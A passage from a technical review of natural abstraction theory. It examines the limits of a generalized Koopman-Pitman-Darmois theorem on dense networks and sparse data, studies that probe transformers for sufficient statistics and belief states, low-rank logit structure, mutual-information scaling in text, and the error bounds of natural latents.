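The repair is to put every factor into the exponential part, with N(B) fixed at its values in x⁰, and let the exceptional factors account for the difference. The number of exceptional factors stays the same, but they are no longer the model's own conditional probabilities. The formal statement in *Natural Abstractions* has the same unmodified factors and needs the same repair. An interpretability researcher who examines units one at a time may therefore find that each needs more than D features, even when D features are enough for the whole distribution.

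### Counting the exceptions

If every Markov blanket contains at most k variables, Wentworth puts the number of exceptions below k²D. His example is a circuit of logic gates in which each gate has two inputs and feeds two others. A gate's blanket consists of its two parents, its two children and each child's other parent, so k = 6 and there are fewer than 36D exceptions.

The exact count, worked out here, is lower, at most 15D exceptions. A gate and its blanket make 7 gates, and their children add 8 more: one more child for each of the two parents, two for each of the two children, and one more for each of the two co-parents. In a circuit of a million gates with D = 10, at least 99.98% of the factors would have to follow the exponential form.

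Wentworth uses the circuit only to illustrate connectivity. Actual logic gates have discrete outputs that their inputs fully determine, so they violate the theorem's other assumptions.

In a Markov chain, k = 2. If variable j is in B, the exceptions are j itself, its neighbours j − 1 and j + 1, and j + 2, which is a child of j + 1. One member of B therefore accounts for four exceptions, which equals k², so "at most" would be safer than "fewer than".

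### Fully connected layers

A layered network has the same pattern, with whole layers in place of single variables. If every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, then a unit's parents are the whole previous layer, its children are the whole next layer, and its children's other parents are the rest of its own layer. The children of all these units add one more layer, so one exceptional unit brings in its own layer, the one before it and the two after it.

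In a twelve-layer network, let B consist of one unit in layer 2, one in layer 6 and one in layer 10. They bring in layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, which is everything. With D = 3 or more, the exceptions can take up the whole network and the theorem places no restriction on it. The width makes no difference. If each layer has 4,096 units, there are 49,152 variables and only three components in the summary, so n is far greater than D, and there is still no guarantee that even one unit follows the exponential form. (The formula k²D is no help here either. It gives 12,287² ≈ 151 million exceptions for each member of B, where the actual number is 16,384.)

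These are worst cases. If all three units were in layer 6, the exceptions would take up only layers 5–8. But the theorem gives no way to know in advance where B will lie.

Other architectures give different counts for twelve layers (worked).

| Network and choice of variables | Exceptions for each member of B | D at which exceptions can cover everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, each layer reads the one before | 4 layers | 3 |
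| Transformer, one stream vector per layer for each of T tokens | 3T + 1 vectors | 4 |
| Transformer, what each layer adds to the stream at the last position | all 12 layers | 1 |
| Convolutional, 3 × 3 filters on a 224 × 224 grid | 108 grid positions, with all their channels | at least 5,576 |

The result in the third row is so bad because each layer's input is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, which makes each layer's addition a direct parent of all the later ones. Interpretability researchers often want to study these additions. Convolutional networks do much better because each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. For a summary of a few hundred numbers, most of the network would fall outside the exceptions.

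### What θ would be

The counts above are based on the assumption that θ affects every unit's factor. Whether this is true depends on what θ is, and most natural choices make the theorem either inapplicable or trivial.

Suppose θ is the network's weights. In a noiseless network, a unit's inputs and weights determine its output exactly, so P(xᵢ | x_pa(i), θ) puts all its probability on one value. This value is generally different for θ and θ₀. The log-ratio φᵢ is then infinite at one of the two values, minus infinity at the other, and undefined (log 0/0) everywhere else, so the proof fails at the start.

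Adding noise to each unit makes the ratios finite but the summary very large. In the exponential form, f(θ) must take different values for weights that produce different behaviour, so D is at least the number of weights that can vary independently. A fully connected layer of 4,096 units has about 16.8 million weights. In a network made of such layers, the exceptions could cover the activations from the first 4 × 4,096² ≈ 67 million separate inputs. For tanh units, no finite number of features gives the exponential form, for the same reason as with the Cauchy distribution.

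Now suppose θ is a fact about the world or the text, such as the language of the prompt, and the trained weights stay fixed. θ affects the network's input, but a hidden unit's behaviour given its own inputs doesn't depend on θ. With a little noise to make the ratios well defined, φᵢ is therefore exactly zero for every hidden unit, and each one satisfies the exponential form with no features. Zero terms create no neighbours, so the network's dense connections no longer matter. Any remaining requirement of the theorem applies to the distribution of the inputs, not to the network.

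The same thing happens if θ stands for distant information inside the network, such as the activations of an early layer, and X for the layers after some later point. The first layer of X can depend on θ. Every layer after that depends only on the layer before it, so its φᵢ are zero.

A task that the model infers from its context is a more promising choice. Suppose θ is the task and a prompt contains many solved examples of it. The examples are independent given θ, so the graph has no links between them and the independent version of the theorem applies. If each example has five input numbers x and an output y = w·x plus normal noise of known variance, with θ = w, the sufficient statistic consists of 20 sums for any number of examples. Five have the form Σ y·xₐ and 15 have the form Σ xₐ·x_b. They describe what an ideal learner has to remember, and a researcher could look for them in a model's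 activations, but the theorem doesn't show that the model computes them.

The dense-network count matters most for a low-dimensional θ that acts on every layer, such as a single number that scales all the weights of a noisy network. D could be small in that case, but the theorem would guarantee nothing for a fully connected network of twelve layers if D were 3 or more.

### Data with local structure

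If θ acts through the data, the relevant graph is the data's graph, which may well be sparse. *Natural Abstractions* extends the theorem from directed graphs to Markov random fields, where links have no direction and each factor covers a group of variables all linked to each other. Physical models often have this form, with each patch of a material interacting only with the patches that touch it.

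In a worked example, an image has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and each pixel interacts with its four nearest neighbours. There are 1,998,000 neighbouring pairs, with one factor for each. Each member of B makes 16 factors exceptions, 4 for its own pairs and 3 for the other pairs of each neighbour. With D = 100, at most 1,600 factors are exceptions, or 0.08%. The theorem is strong here because it has so few exceptions, and this is the situation Wentworth had in mind.

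Photographs fit the theorem less well because distant pixels share causes. Suppose the lighting varies from picture to picture and affects every pixel. If the model leaves the lighting out, averaging over it links every pixel to every other. If the model includes the lighting as a variable, it is a parent of every pixel. Any exceptional pixel then has the lighting as a neighbour, and all the lighting's children become exceptions, so the theorem constrains nothing at D = 1. Wentworth warned that the exceptions around a variable directly connected to most of the graph could include most of the model. An exception next to such a variable is enough to cause this.

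The remaining option is to include the lighting in θ. The graph can then stay sparse, but G must also summarize the evidence about the lighting. The same is true of every other widely shared cause, such as the camera, the weather or the photographer's style.

Text has longer direct links. If each word depends directly on the 1,000 words before it, a member of B accounts for 3,001 exceptions, and four of them can cover a document of 10,000 words. (Words are also discrete, so they would need a continuous encoding first.)

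### Does a small θ give a small summary?

Soares, who had criticized Wentworth's reliance on infinite systems, also worked through gKPD. He accepted the theorem but objected that it assumes a summary function G, without explaining why such summaries exist so often or how to find them. In a gas, G estimates the energy from a sample of molecules. On a turning gear, it estimates the angular momentum from a patch of metal, and in a survey of people's heights it computes a mean and a variance. Soares argued that once someone has found such a summary, it takes little more work to get to an exponential family.

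Wentworth first replied that the question reduces to θ being small. If little information connects distant parts of the world, he argued, it should be easy to summarize what local observations reveal about that information. Soares disagreed because θ is the information that makes distant things independent, G is a summary of the evidence about θ, and the theorem depends on the size of G. Wentworth then agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and said he had kept failing to distinguish θ from G.

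The Cauchy distribution shows that the gap is real, since its centre is a single number but has no exact smooth summary smaller than the sample. Wentworth's reply is correct in one sense of "small", because m − 1 log-likelihood ratios are always sufficient if θ has only m possible values. But this bound grows exponentially with the number of bits in θ, from 1,023 ratios for 10 bits to about a million for 20 bits.

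Soares went further and compared assuming G to assuming the conclusion. For independent, identically distributed data that is nearly right, because the summary and the exponential form imply each other. In the graph version, the premise is only that some smooth D-component function of the data exists. Even after the repair, the conclusion adds that a sum of local terms can replace most of this function.

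### The failed link to redundant information

Wentworth planned to supply the missing pieces. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines an abstraction as information that appears in many places at once, as a gear's rotation appears in every patch of the gear. Repeatedly resampling each variable given all the others isolates this information, because information held in only one place is lost.

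The plan was to apply gKPD with the final redrawn state X^∞ as the data, the original state X⁰ as the parameter θ, and the conserved information as the summary G. This would have given the maximum-entropy form that Wentworth was aiming for in *Maxent and Abstractions*. The plan required the conserved information to be low-dimensional and the distribution of X^∞ given X⁰ to have the same sparse graph as the original system.

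No theorem established the first, and the proof of the second turned out to be wrong. Wentworth gave an 80% chance that the whole statement is false, and Chan, Lang and Jenner reported that he had no further evidence for it.

The graph may not be sparse, because conditioning on a shared quantity can create links. For example, the results of a hundred separate dice are independent, but once you know their total, each die carries information about all the others. Even a correct proof would have assumed a sparse graph, so it would not have applied to a fully connected network.

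### Small violations

Real data will satisfy the assumptions only approximately. Wentworth considered his proof methods "smooth", meaning that small violations of the assumptions should cause only small violations of the conclusion. He therefore expected approximate summaries on approximately sparse graphs to give approximately exponential distributions. This is plausible for a small system, but he didn't derive an error bound, and a small error can become large in three places.

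The proof uses derivatives, and a function can be small while its derivative is large. Suppose a summary reproduces the log-ratios up to an error of 0.01·sin(10,000x). The error never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative reaches 100, so the matrix of derivatives may be far from rank D. We would also have to assume that the error's derivatives are small.

Even then, the errors accumulate when the proof integrates over the variables. If each column of derivatives lies within 0.001 of the D directions and each of a million variables moves by 1, the log-ratio can be off by up to 1,000 nats. The errors might partly cancel, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The theorem is meant for systems in which n is much larger than D, where errors can accumulate the most.

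Approximate sparsity has the same weakness. Suppose a researcher makes a dense layer sparse by ignoring every weak connection, and this removes 4,000 inputs to a unit, each with a typical effect of 0.01. If the effects have random signs, their total is typically about 0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63, but if they all have the same sign, it is about 40.

Much also depends on what "approximate summary" means. For example, it would be badly wrong to infer from a good one-number summary of Cauchy data that one exponential feature is enough.

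## Testing trained models for small summaries and exponential form

gKPD assumes that a small summary G exists. In a trained model, researchers can look for one. If good predictions need only a few numbers from the text so far, those numbers may be readable in the activations, or their existence may show in the output probabilities. Two kinds of experiment use synthetic data, where the ideal summary is known. Two others use ordinary text, where nobody knows it.

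### Probing for a known statistic

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, trained small transformers on sequences drawn from three exponential families whose sufficient statistics are well known. In the main data set, each sequence consisted of 500 independent draws from a normal distribution with its own random mean and precision (the inverse of the variance). Two other data sets used the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a biased coin, and the exponential distribution.

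The argument for expecting the statistic inside the network uses predictive sufficiency. A summary s is predictive sufficient if

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁, …, xₙ))

A transformer computes its next prediction from the vector at the last position. If its predictions are perfect, that vector must be predictive sufficient. For exchangeable data, this is equivalent to ordinary sufficiency, so the vector must determine the posterior over the unknown parameters. It may also contain much more information, since the whole sequence is a sufficient statistic too.

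The transformers had three layers and used 128-dimensional vectors. After training one on 10,000 sequences, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its last-position vectors for 3,000 new sequences and tested the probe on another 1,000. The probe's estimates closely followed the true statistics, even when the new sequences came from outside the training distribution, with means centred on 5 instead of 1. Higher moments of the posterior were harder to recover with a linear probe, and a probe with one hidden layer did better.

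A vector of 128 numbers could store the first few observations themselves, and a probe could then compute their mean from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to recover each of the first ten observations from the vector at the tenth position. The probe recovered the tenth exactly and the other nine only roughly. Some correlation between the vector and each observation is unavoidable, because every observation carries information about the distribution it came from.

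Another data set used distributions outside the exponential families. Each sequence consisted of points drawn uniformly from an unknown rectangle whose sides lay on the lines of a seven-by-seven grid. There are 28 ways to choose the left and right sides and 28 ways to choose the top and bottom, which gives 784 possible rectangles, and the probe had to output a probability for each. As with the uniform distribution on an interval, the support changes with the parameter, and a few extreme values hold all the information about the parameter, however many points there are. For the rectangle, these are the smallest and largest horizontal and vertical coordinates.

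| Points in the sequence | Accuracy, equal cells | Accuracy, unequal cells |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 66% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 88.5% |

With 20 points and equal cells, an ideal observer would identify the true rectangle about 98% of the time (calculated here). The observer picks the smallest grid rectangle that contains all the points, and is wrong only if an outer row or column of the true rectangle contains no points. So some information was missing from the vector, or the linear probe couldn't recover it. Still, the transformer learned most of a small summary for a family that isn't exponential, so finding such a summary in a network is not evidence that the data have exponential form.

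KPD implies that if the data were 500 Cauchy observations with an unknown centre, no continuous vector of 128 numbers could be an exact sufficient statistic, so no transformer of this width could predict the data perfectly. But the failure would be very hard to detect, because ten sums are nearly sufficient when the centre lies between −1 and 1.

The normal data also show how a probe can mislead. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best strategy under the training loss was to predict the mean of the sequence so far, which doesn't require the variance. They took the successful recovery of the variance as a sign that the transformer infers the full sufficient statistic, but it may be a by-product. An attention head that weights all positions equally averages whatever the previous layer computed, and the average of almost any curved function of x depends on the variance. Even an untrained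 network might therefore pass this test to some degree. The experiments only read the vectors. To find out whether the model uses the variance, one would have to alter the part of the vector that encodes it and see whether the predictions change.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Small summaries also exist for some data that aren't independent. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can assign a probability to each possible state, and these probabilities together are called a belief. The belief is a predictively sufficient summary of the tokens so far. With m hidden states, it has m − 1 free components, however long the text is.

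Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after token x as

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / ( η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1 )

Here η is the belief written as a row of probabilities. Each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one given state to another. The denominator, where 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

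One example is a process that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts with no idea which of the three steps comes next. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came up 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer gives probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If a 0 follows, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance that the next token is 0 is now one half, as it was at the start, but the observer's beliefs at these two points lead to different predictions for later tokens. A model trained only to predict the next token therefore has to keep distinctions that don't affect the next token yet.

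The first main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the process's output and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief for each input. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%, the error was about the same. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't something linear regression would find in any large cloud of points.

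Their other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. For pairs of inputs, Shai and colleagues compared distances in the transformer's representation with distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). For distances between next-token predictions, R² was only 0.31. The linear regression recovered the full set of beliefs only from the activations of all layers joined together, not from any single layer, so the network may never hold the whole summary in one place.

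Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with four hidden states and 64 tokens. A linear probe on the vector after n tokens recovered the belief about the next state with about 91% accuracy. Accuracy for the same belief, by then outdated, fell to about 67% on the vector one token later. The later vector was computed from all the same tokens plus one more, so the drop suggests that the transformer partly overwrites a belief that is no longer needed.

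These results are good evidence that training can find a small summary of dependent data. They say little about exponential form. If θ is the hidden state, three possible values are too few for the exponential form to restrict anything. And if θ is the belief itself, the distribution over futures is a weighted average,

P(future | η) = Σₛ ηₛ · P(future | s)

so the belief acts linearly on probabilities. In an exponential family, the parameter functions act linearly on log-probabilities.

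A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the three-bit process perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. Linear regression would miss its summary. A successful regression doesn't show that the network uses the representation the regression recovers, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their networks use these representations to carry out Bayesian updates.

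Follow-up work by Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks. But the processes are tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief to have more components than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model could keep only a compressed version. This kind of test can't be run on ordinary text, such as a novel, because nobody can compute the correct belief for it.

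### What the output layer forces

For a single token, the output layer forces the exponential form, whatever the training data. If φ(h) is the final vector after the history h and ψ(y) is the learned vector for token y, the softmax function turns their dot products into probabilities:

P(y | h) = exp( φ(h) · ψ(y) ) / Z(h)

A model with a few thousand dimensions can't produce every possible pattern of probabilities over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Machine-learning researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

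*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) explains why low rank for the next token need not carry over to longer continuations. In a worked example, a model has the vocabulary "yes" and "no". After a ten-token history followed by a ten-token string, it favours "yes" if the string repeats the history and "no" if it doesn't. Every next-token prediction is then a multiple of a single pattern, so the one-token rank is 1. Now consider a table with a row for each of the 1,024 histories and a column for each of the 1,024 strings, in the same order, with +1 where the model favours "yes" and −1 where it favours "no". The diagonal is +1 and everything else is −1, so the table has rank 1,024. Low rank over longer continuations is therefore a real finding about a model, unlike low rank for the next token.

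### The rank for longer continuations

Golowich and colleagues built such tables for five trained models: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama and Gemma with 1 billion each, and Mamba with 1.4 billion. Each row is a history h, and each column is a pair of a future f and a token z. The entry is the log-probability of z after h followed by f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens in that position. Most pairs of histories and futures come from different texts, so the model is usually scoring text such as the start of one encyclopedia article joined to the end of another.

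The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, cut from Wikipedia passages of up to 200 characters. Tables covering the full vocabulary would have been too big to store, so the researchers kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. Runs with 200 tokens, or with 50 random ones, gave similar results.

A table's rank can be measured from its singular values, which are the sizes, from largest to smallest, of the simple rank-1 patterns that add up to the table. In a table of rank 100, all singular values after the hundredth are zero. In the tables from real models, the singular values never reached zero but shrank roughly as a power law, with the ith value proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536.

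The squared error left after keeping the first r patterns is the sum of the remaining squared singular values, i^(−2α). If α is above 1/2, this sum converges, and for any given relative accuracy, a single value of r is enough for tables of every size. If α is below 1/2, the required r grows in proportion to the size of the table. OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374 before training, which is below 1/2, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

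If the power law held exactly for every singular value, the fixed r could still be very large, because an exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold (worked).

| Histories in the table | Squared error left at rank 500 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24% |
| No limit | 61% |

Reducing the error in the unlimited table to 10% would require a rank of about 4 × 10¹³. Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of their fit, so these percentages describe the variation that remains after the first pattern. They also observed that α tends to fall slightly as the tables grow. If it fell below 1/2, no fixed rank would be enough.

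Squared error may be too strict a standard, since a large error in the score of a very unlikely token hardly changes the prediction. The researchers therefore also turned each approximate table back into next-token probabilities and measured their average KL divergence from the model's own. The divergence fell steadily as a power of the rank, at similar rates for small and large tables. This is better evidence for a useful small summary than the squared error is, though the summary is only approximate.

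They then used the linear structure to generate text. Their procedure writes the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories, then produces a continuation token by token by combining the model's scores for those histories. Over 15 tokens, the result stayed closer to the real model than OLMo-1b did with only its last five tokens of context. When the researchers fitted the weights using next-token scores alone, the first token was good but later ones quickly went wrong. This difference distinguishes the built-in one-token structure from the structure over longer stretches. The procedure still depends on the target, because fitting the weights required the model's scores for the target prompt followed by many futures.

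The main row patterns overlapped substantially between every pair of trained models, which is the result closest to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. If one model treats a history as a certain mixture of others, another model tends to do so too. These patterns also persisted when randomly shuffled tokens replaced the futures. Some of the overlap may come from shared architecture, since even the untrained model overlapped with the trained ones slightly more than chance predicts.

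### Low rank, small summaries and exponential form

Exact low rank would guarantee a small summary. Golowich and colleagues proved that these tables have rank at most d for every split of the text if and only if the model is equivalent to a simple recurrent machine. The machine keeps d numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and passes the result through a linear map and a softmax. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (December 2025) starts from the same property to study learning a model from its outputs.

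The converse is false, as two coins can show (worked). One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone secretly picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. The number of heads minus the number of tails, k, is a sufficient summary at every length. The log-odds that the next toss is heads are

ln( (0.9 · 9ᵏ + 0.1) / (0.1 · 9ᵏ + 0.9) )

which is 0 for k = 0, 1.52 for k = 1 and 2.09 for k = 2. If a history contributes 0 or 1 to k and a future also contributes 0 or 1, the rows of the table are (0, 1.52) and (1.52, 2.09). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is already 2. Longer histories and futures keep raising it without limit. A researcher who relied on exact rank would conclude that this process has no small summary, although one whole number is enough.

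Low rank in these tables also falls short of the exponential form for a whole continuation. The log-probability of a continuation z₁, …, z_T is a sum of scores minus a sum of normalizing terms:

log P(z₁, …, z_T | h) = Σₜ score(zₜ | h, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) − Σₜ log Z(h, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

If the rank is d, the first sum is a dot product between d numbers from the history and d numbers from the continuation. In an exponential family, the normalizer may depend only on the history, but here every normalizing term after the first also depends on part of the continuation. Golowich and colleagues therefore found approximate exponential form for one token at a time, at any later position, with the same few numbers describing the history throughout. The softmax layer alone doesn't guarantee this result, which is still weaker than the formula Wentworth wanted.

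### Information between two halves of a text

Whether any fixed number of components can be enough depends on how much information a text's past gives about its future. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by splitting passages of different lengths L, in tokens, into a first part X and a second part Y and measuring their mutual information, I(X;Y).

The true probabilities of English text are unknown, so they used those of a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate is the average of

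log q(Y | X) − log q(Y)

where q is the model's probability. It measures how much easier the second part is to predict for a model that has read the first. As a check, the researchers used another estimator, which compares each second part with second parts from other passages. They applied both to Wikipedia and to a collection of books published before 1919.

The information grew roughly as a power of the length, L^β, across thousands of tokens. For passages split unevenly, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the data, the split and the estimator. Earlier researchers had conjectured such growth and, using much shorter texts or compression programs, reported exponents between 0.5 and 0.95.

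A summary of D numbers with b bits each can carry at most D · b bits. By the data processing inequality, it can't tell a model more about the second part than that. If the information keeps growing, no fixed D at fixed precision can be enough for texts of every length. One of the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted is 2.01 · L^0.79 nats, which gives these minimum sizes (worked):

| Length in tokens | Shared information | Fewest 16-bit numbers that could carry it |
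|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2,070 bits | 130 |
| 1 million | 159,000 bits | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 6.1 million bits | 379,000 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the measurements. Over that distance, the power law might bend or level off.

Even the minimum can be far too low, because an exact summary may need more bits than it shares with the future. In the two-coin example, the past can share at most 1 bit with the future, namely which coin it is. But an exact summary must store k, because every value of k implies slightly different odds, and after 100 tosses this takes about 4.6 bits on average (worked).

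The estimate also depends on the model q. The estimate's error is the difference between how badly q models Y alone and how badly it models Y given X. Long-range dependencies are harder to model, so Chen and colleagues think their estimates are too low for long texts and the true exponent is higher. Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 both gave lower estimates than the 405B model at long lengths, which fits this explanation. These differences also mean that part of the curve reflects the model's ability rather than the text.

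Mutual information between single tokens instead falls as a power of the distance between them. Chen and colleagues warn against using it to judge long-range structure, because it can suggest a strong long-range dependency even when remembering one symbol is enough to predict the rest of the text. If every token is the same random symbol, for example, two tokens share the same information at any distance, but the two halves of the text share no more than two neighbouring tokens do.

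Wentworth's claim is about information at a distance, but the two halves in this experiment are adjacent, so much of the information they share may come from a sentence that the split cuts in two. That sentence can't explain why the shared information grows with length, though. Doubling the length at an exponent of 0.79 multiplies the information by 1.73, and the increase has to involve the added text further from the split. Leaving a gap between the two parts, and widening it, would test his claim more directly. Growth in the total information also doesn't rule out a small summary for one chosen θ, such as the topic or the language.

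### Fixed state and growing context

Recurrent models and state-space models such as Mamba process text one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size. That state is an exact summary of the history for everything the model will later generate, so the summary dimension is bounded by design and researchers know where to find the summary. A standard transformer instead stores key and value vectors for every earlier token at every layer, which attention uses. This store grows in proportion to the text until the context window is full. The last vector is enough to predict the next token, but the tokens after that depend on the whole store.

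Chen and colleagues conclude that a transformer meets the minimum automatically, whereas a recurrent model must get bigger as texts get longer. They compared GPT-2 models with Mamba and its successor Mamba2. On synthetic Gaussian data designed to have power-law growth, GPT-2's error stayed about the same across lengths and positions. Small Mamba models did worse further into the sequence, and a Mamba model had to be much larger to match GPT-2 at 4,096 tokens.

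In 4,096-token passages from books, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million predicted about equally well at early positions, but GPT-2 did better at later ones. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters did worse than a Mamba with 790 million at early positions but had caught up by the later ones.

The direction of these results matches the theory, but the capacity bound is unlikely to explain the gap on books. The fitted curve implies that 130 numbers could carry the information shared within 4,096 tokens, and a Mamba model's state contains far more than that. More plausibly, these models didn't learn to store the right information, or stored it in a form that later steps couldn't use well. Chen and colleagues add that Mamba's compute grows only linearly with length, so a larger Mamba can still take less compute to run than a smaller transformer.

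The growing store is compatible with the low-rank tables, which fitted both Mamba and the transformers, because Golowich and colleagues used passages of at most 200 characters, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, the curve from Chen and colleagues gives only about 64 bits of shared information, which four 16-bit numbers could carry. Tables built from histories of several thousand tokens would show whether the rank needed for a given accuracy rises with text length.

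## Natural latents: conditions with error bounds for finite systems

A latent is a variable in a model that explains observations but is not itself directly observed, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents at the end of 2023, mainly because the earlier results handled approximation badly. Their theory starts from two parts of a finite system and measures, in bits, how far a latent is from capturing exactly what those parts share. It does not require an infinite chain or an exponential family.

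### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts, for example two separate chunks of a gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. In the approximate version, I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med.
2. *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε_red.

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁. In the gas, the temperature roughly meets both conditions, because either chunk gives a precise estimate of it and collisions have made one chunk's other details unrelated to the other's.

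Wentworth's 2022 formulation also relied on redundancy, but it defined redundant information as whatever survives endless resampling. In one of his examples, someone measures a stick N times with error σ, then alternately redraws the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. After T rounds, the average measurement drifts by about σ√(2T/N). With 10,000 measurements, it drifts by about 0.1σ after 50 rounds and 14σ after a million. Whether the length counts as an abstraction therefore depends on whether T or N goes to infinity first. The new condition avoids this problem because it involves no repeated process.

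In the exact case, redundancy means that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂. This is the deterministic constraint from the telephone theorem. Mediation adds that the common value of f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) accounts for all the information the two parts share.

Many pairs of variables have no good natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in ten. If Λ is X₁, mediation is exact, but X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. If Λ is constant, redundancy is exact, but X₁ and X₂ still share 0.53 bits of information. No function of the two bits has a smaller total error than Λ = X₁.

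### When one agent's latent determines another's

The main theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent. X₁ always mediates, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too.

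For the other direction, let Λ be a latent that mediates and Λ′ one that is redundant. The errors add up to

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the theorem using mutual information, and in those terms a proof takes only a few lines. First split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ removes and the part that it leaves:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

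The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′. The other term can only grow if we add X₂ to Λ′, so

I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

The final ε_red appears because X₂ also nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ can add little information about it. With ε_med = 0.01 and ε_red = 0.02, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The best guess of her latent from his is then wrong at most 2.5% of the time, because its error rate is at most half the remaining entropy in bits.

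If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information up to these errors.

The inequality is easier to use on a network because it needs only one latent to mediate and only the other to be redundant. Suppose a recurrent model generates two pages, and either page alone determines their language to within 0.01 bits. The model generates the second page only from its internal state, so the state at the page break mediates exactly between the pages. That state must therefore determine the language to within 0.02 bits, whatever the architecture and weights, even if the pages share more than their language.

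### A coin and two batches of flips

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, takes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant, since the two batches have different medians only if the bias is close to one half.

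Let Λ′ be the first batch's median. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate tightens this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

The error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of flips in a batch. The table uses a normal approximation, which reproduces the 0.058 (worked).

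| Flips per batch | Uncertainty about the median given the other batch | Theorem's bound given the bias | Actual uncertainty given the bias | Bits the batches share given the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 2.9 |

The bound is about three times the true value, which is good for such a general result. Although the median is a good redundant variable, it is a poor natural latent because its mediation error, shown in the last column, grows with the batch size. Larger batches give more precise estimates of the bias, so a single bit captures less of what they have in common.

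*$500 Bounty Problem* suggests that, for a similar coin with its bias printed on a label, the first bit of the label is a natural latent for two batches of 200 flips. If every bias is equally likely, the batches still share about 1.8 of their 2.7 bits of mutual information once that first bit is known, so the first bit fails mediation for the same reason (worked).

The exact bias has the opposite problem. No finite batch determines all of its infinitely many digits, so H(Λ | X₁) is infinite.

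### Latents that contain noise

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker form of redundancy that allows latents like the exact bias. It requires only that each part add little information about Λ once the other is known, so I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) must be small. They call such latents stochastic, because Λ may include random noise unrelated to either part. They now prefer the stricter, deterministic version because it gives a much clearer guarantee of translation.

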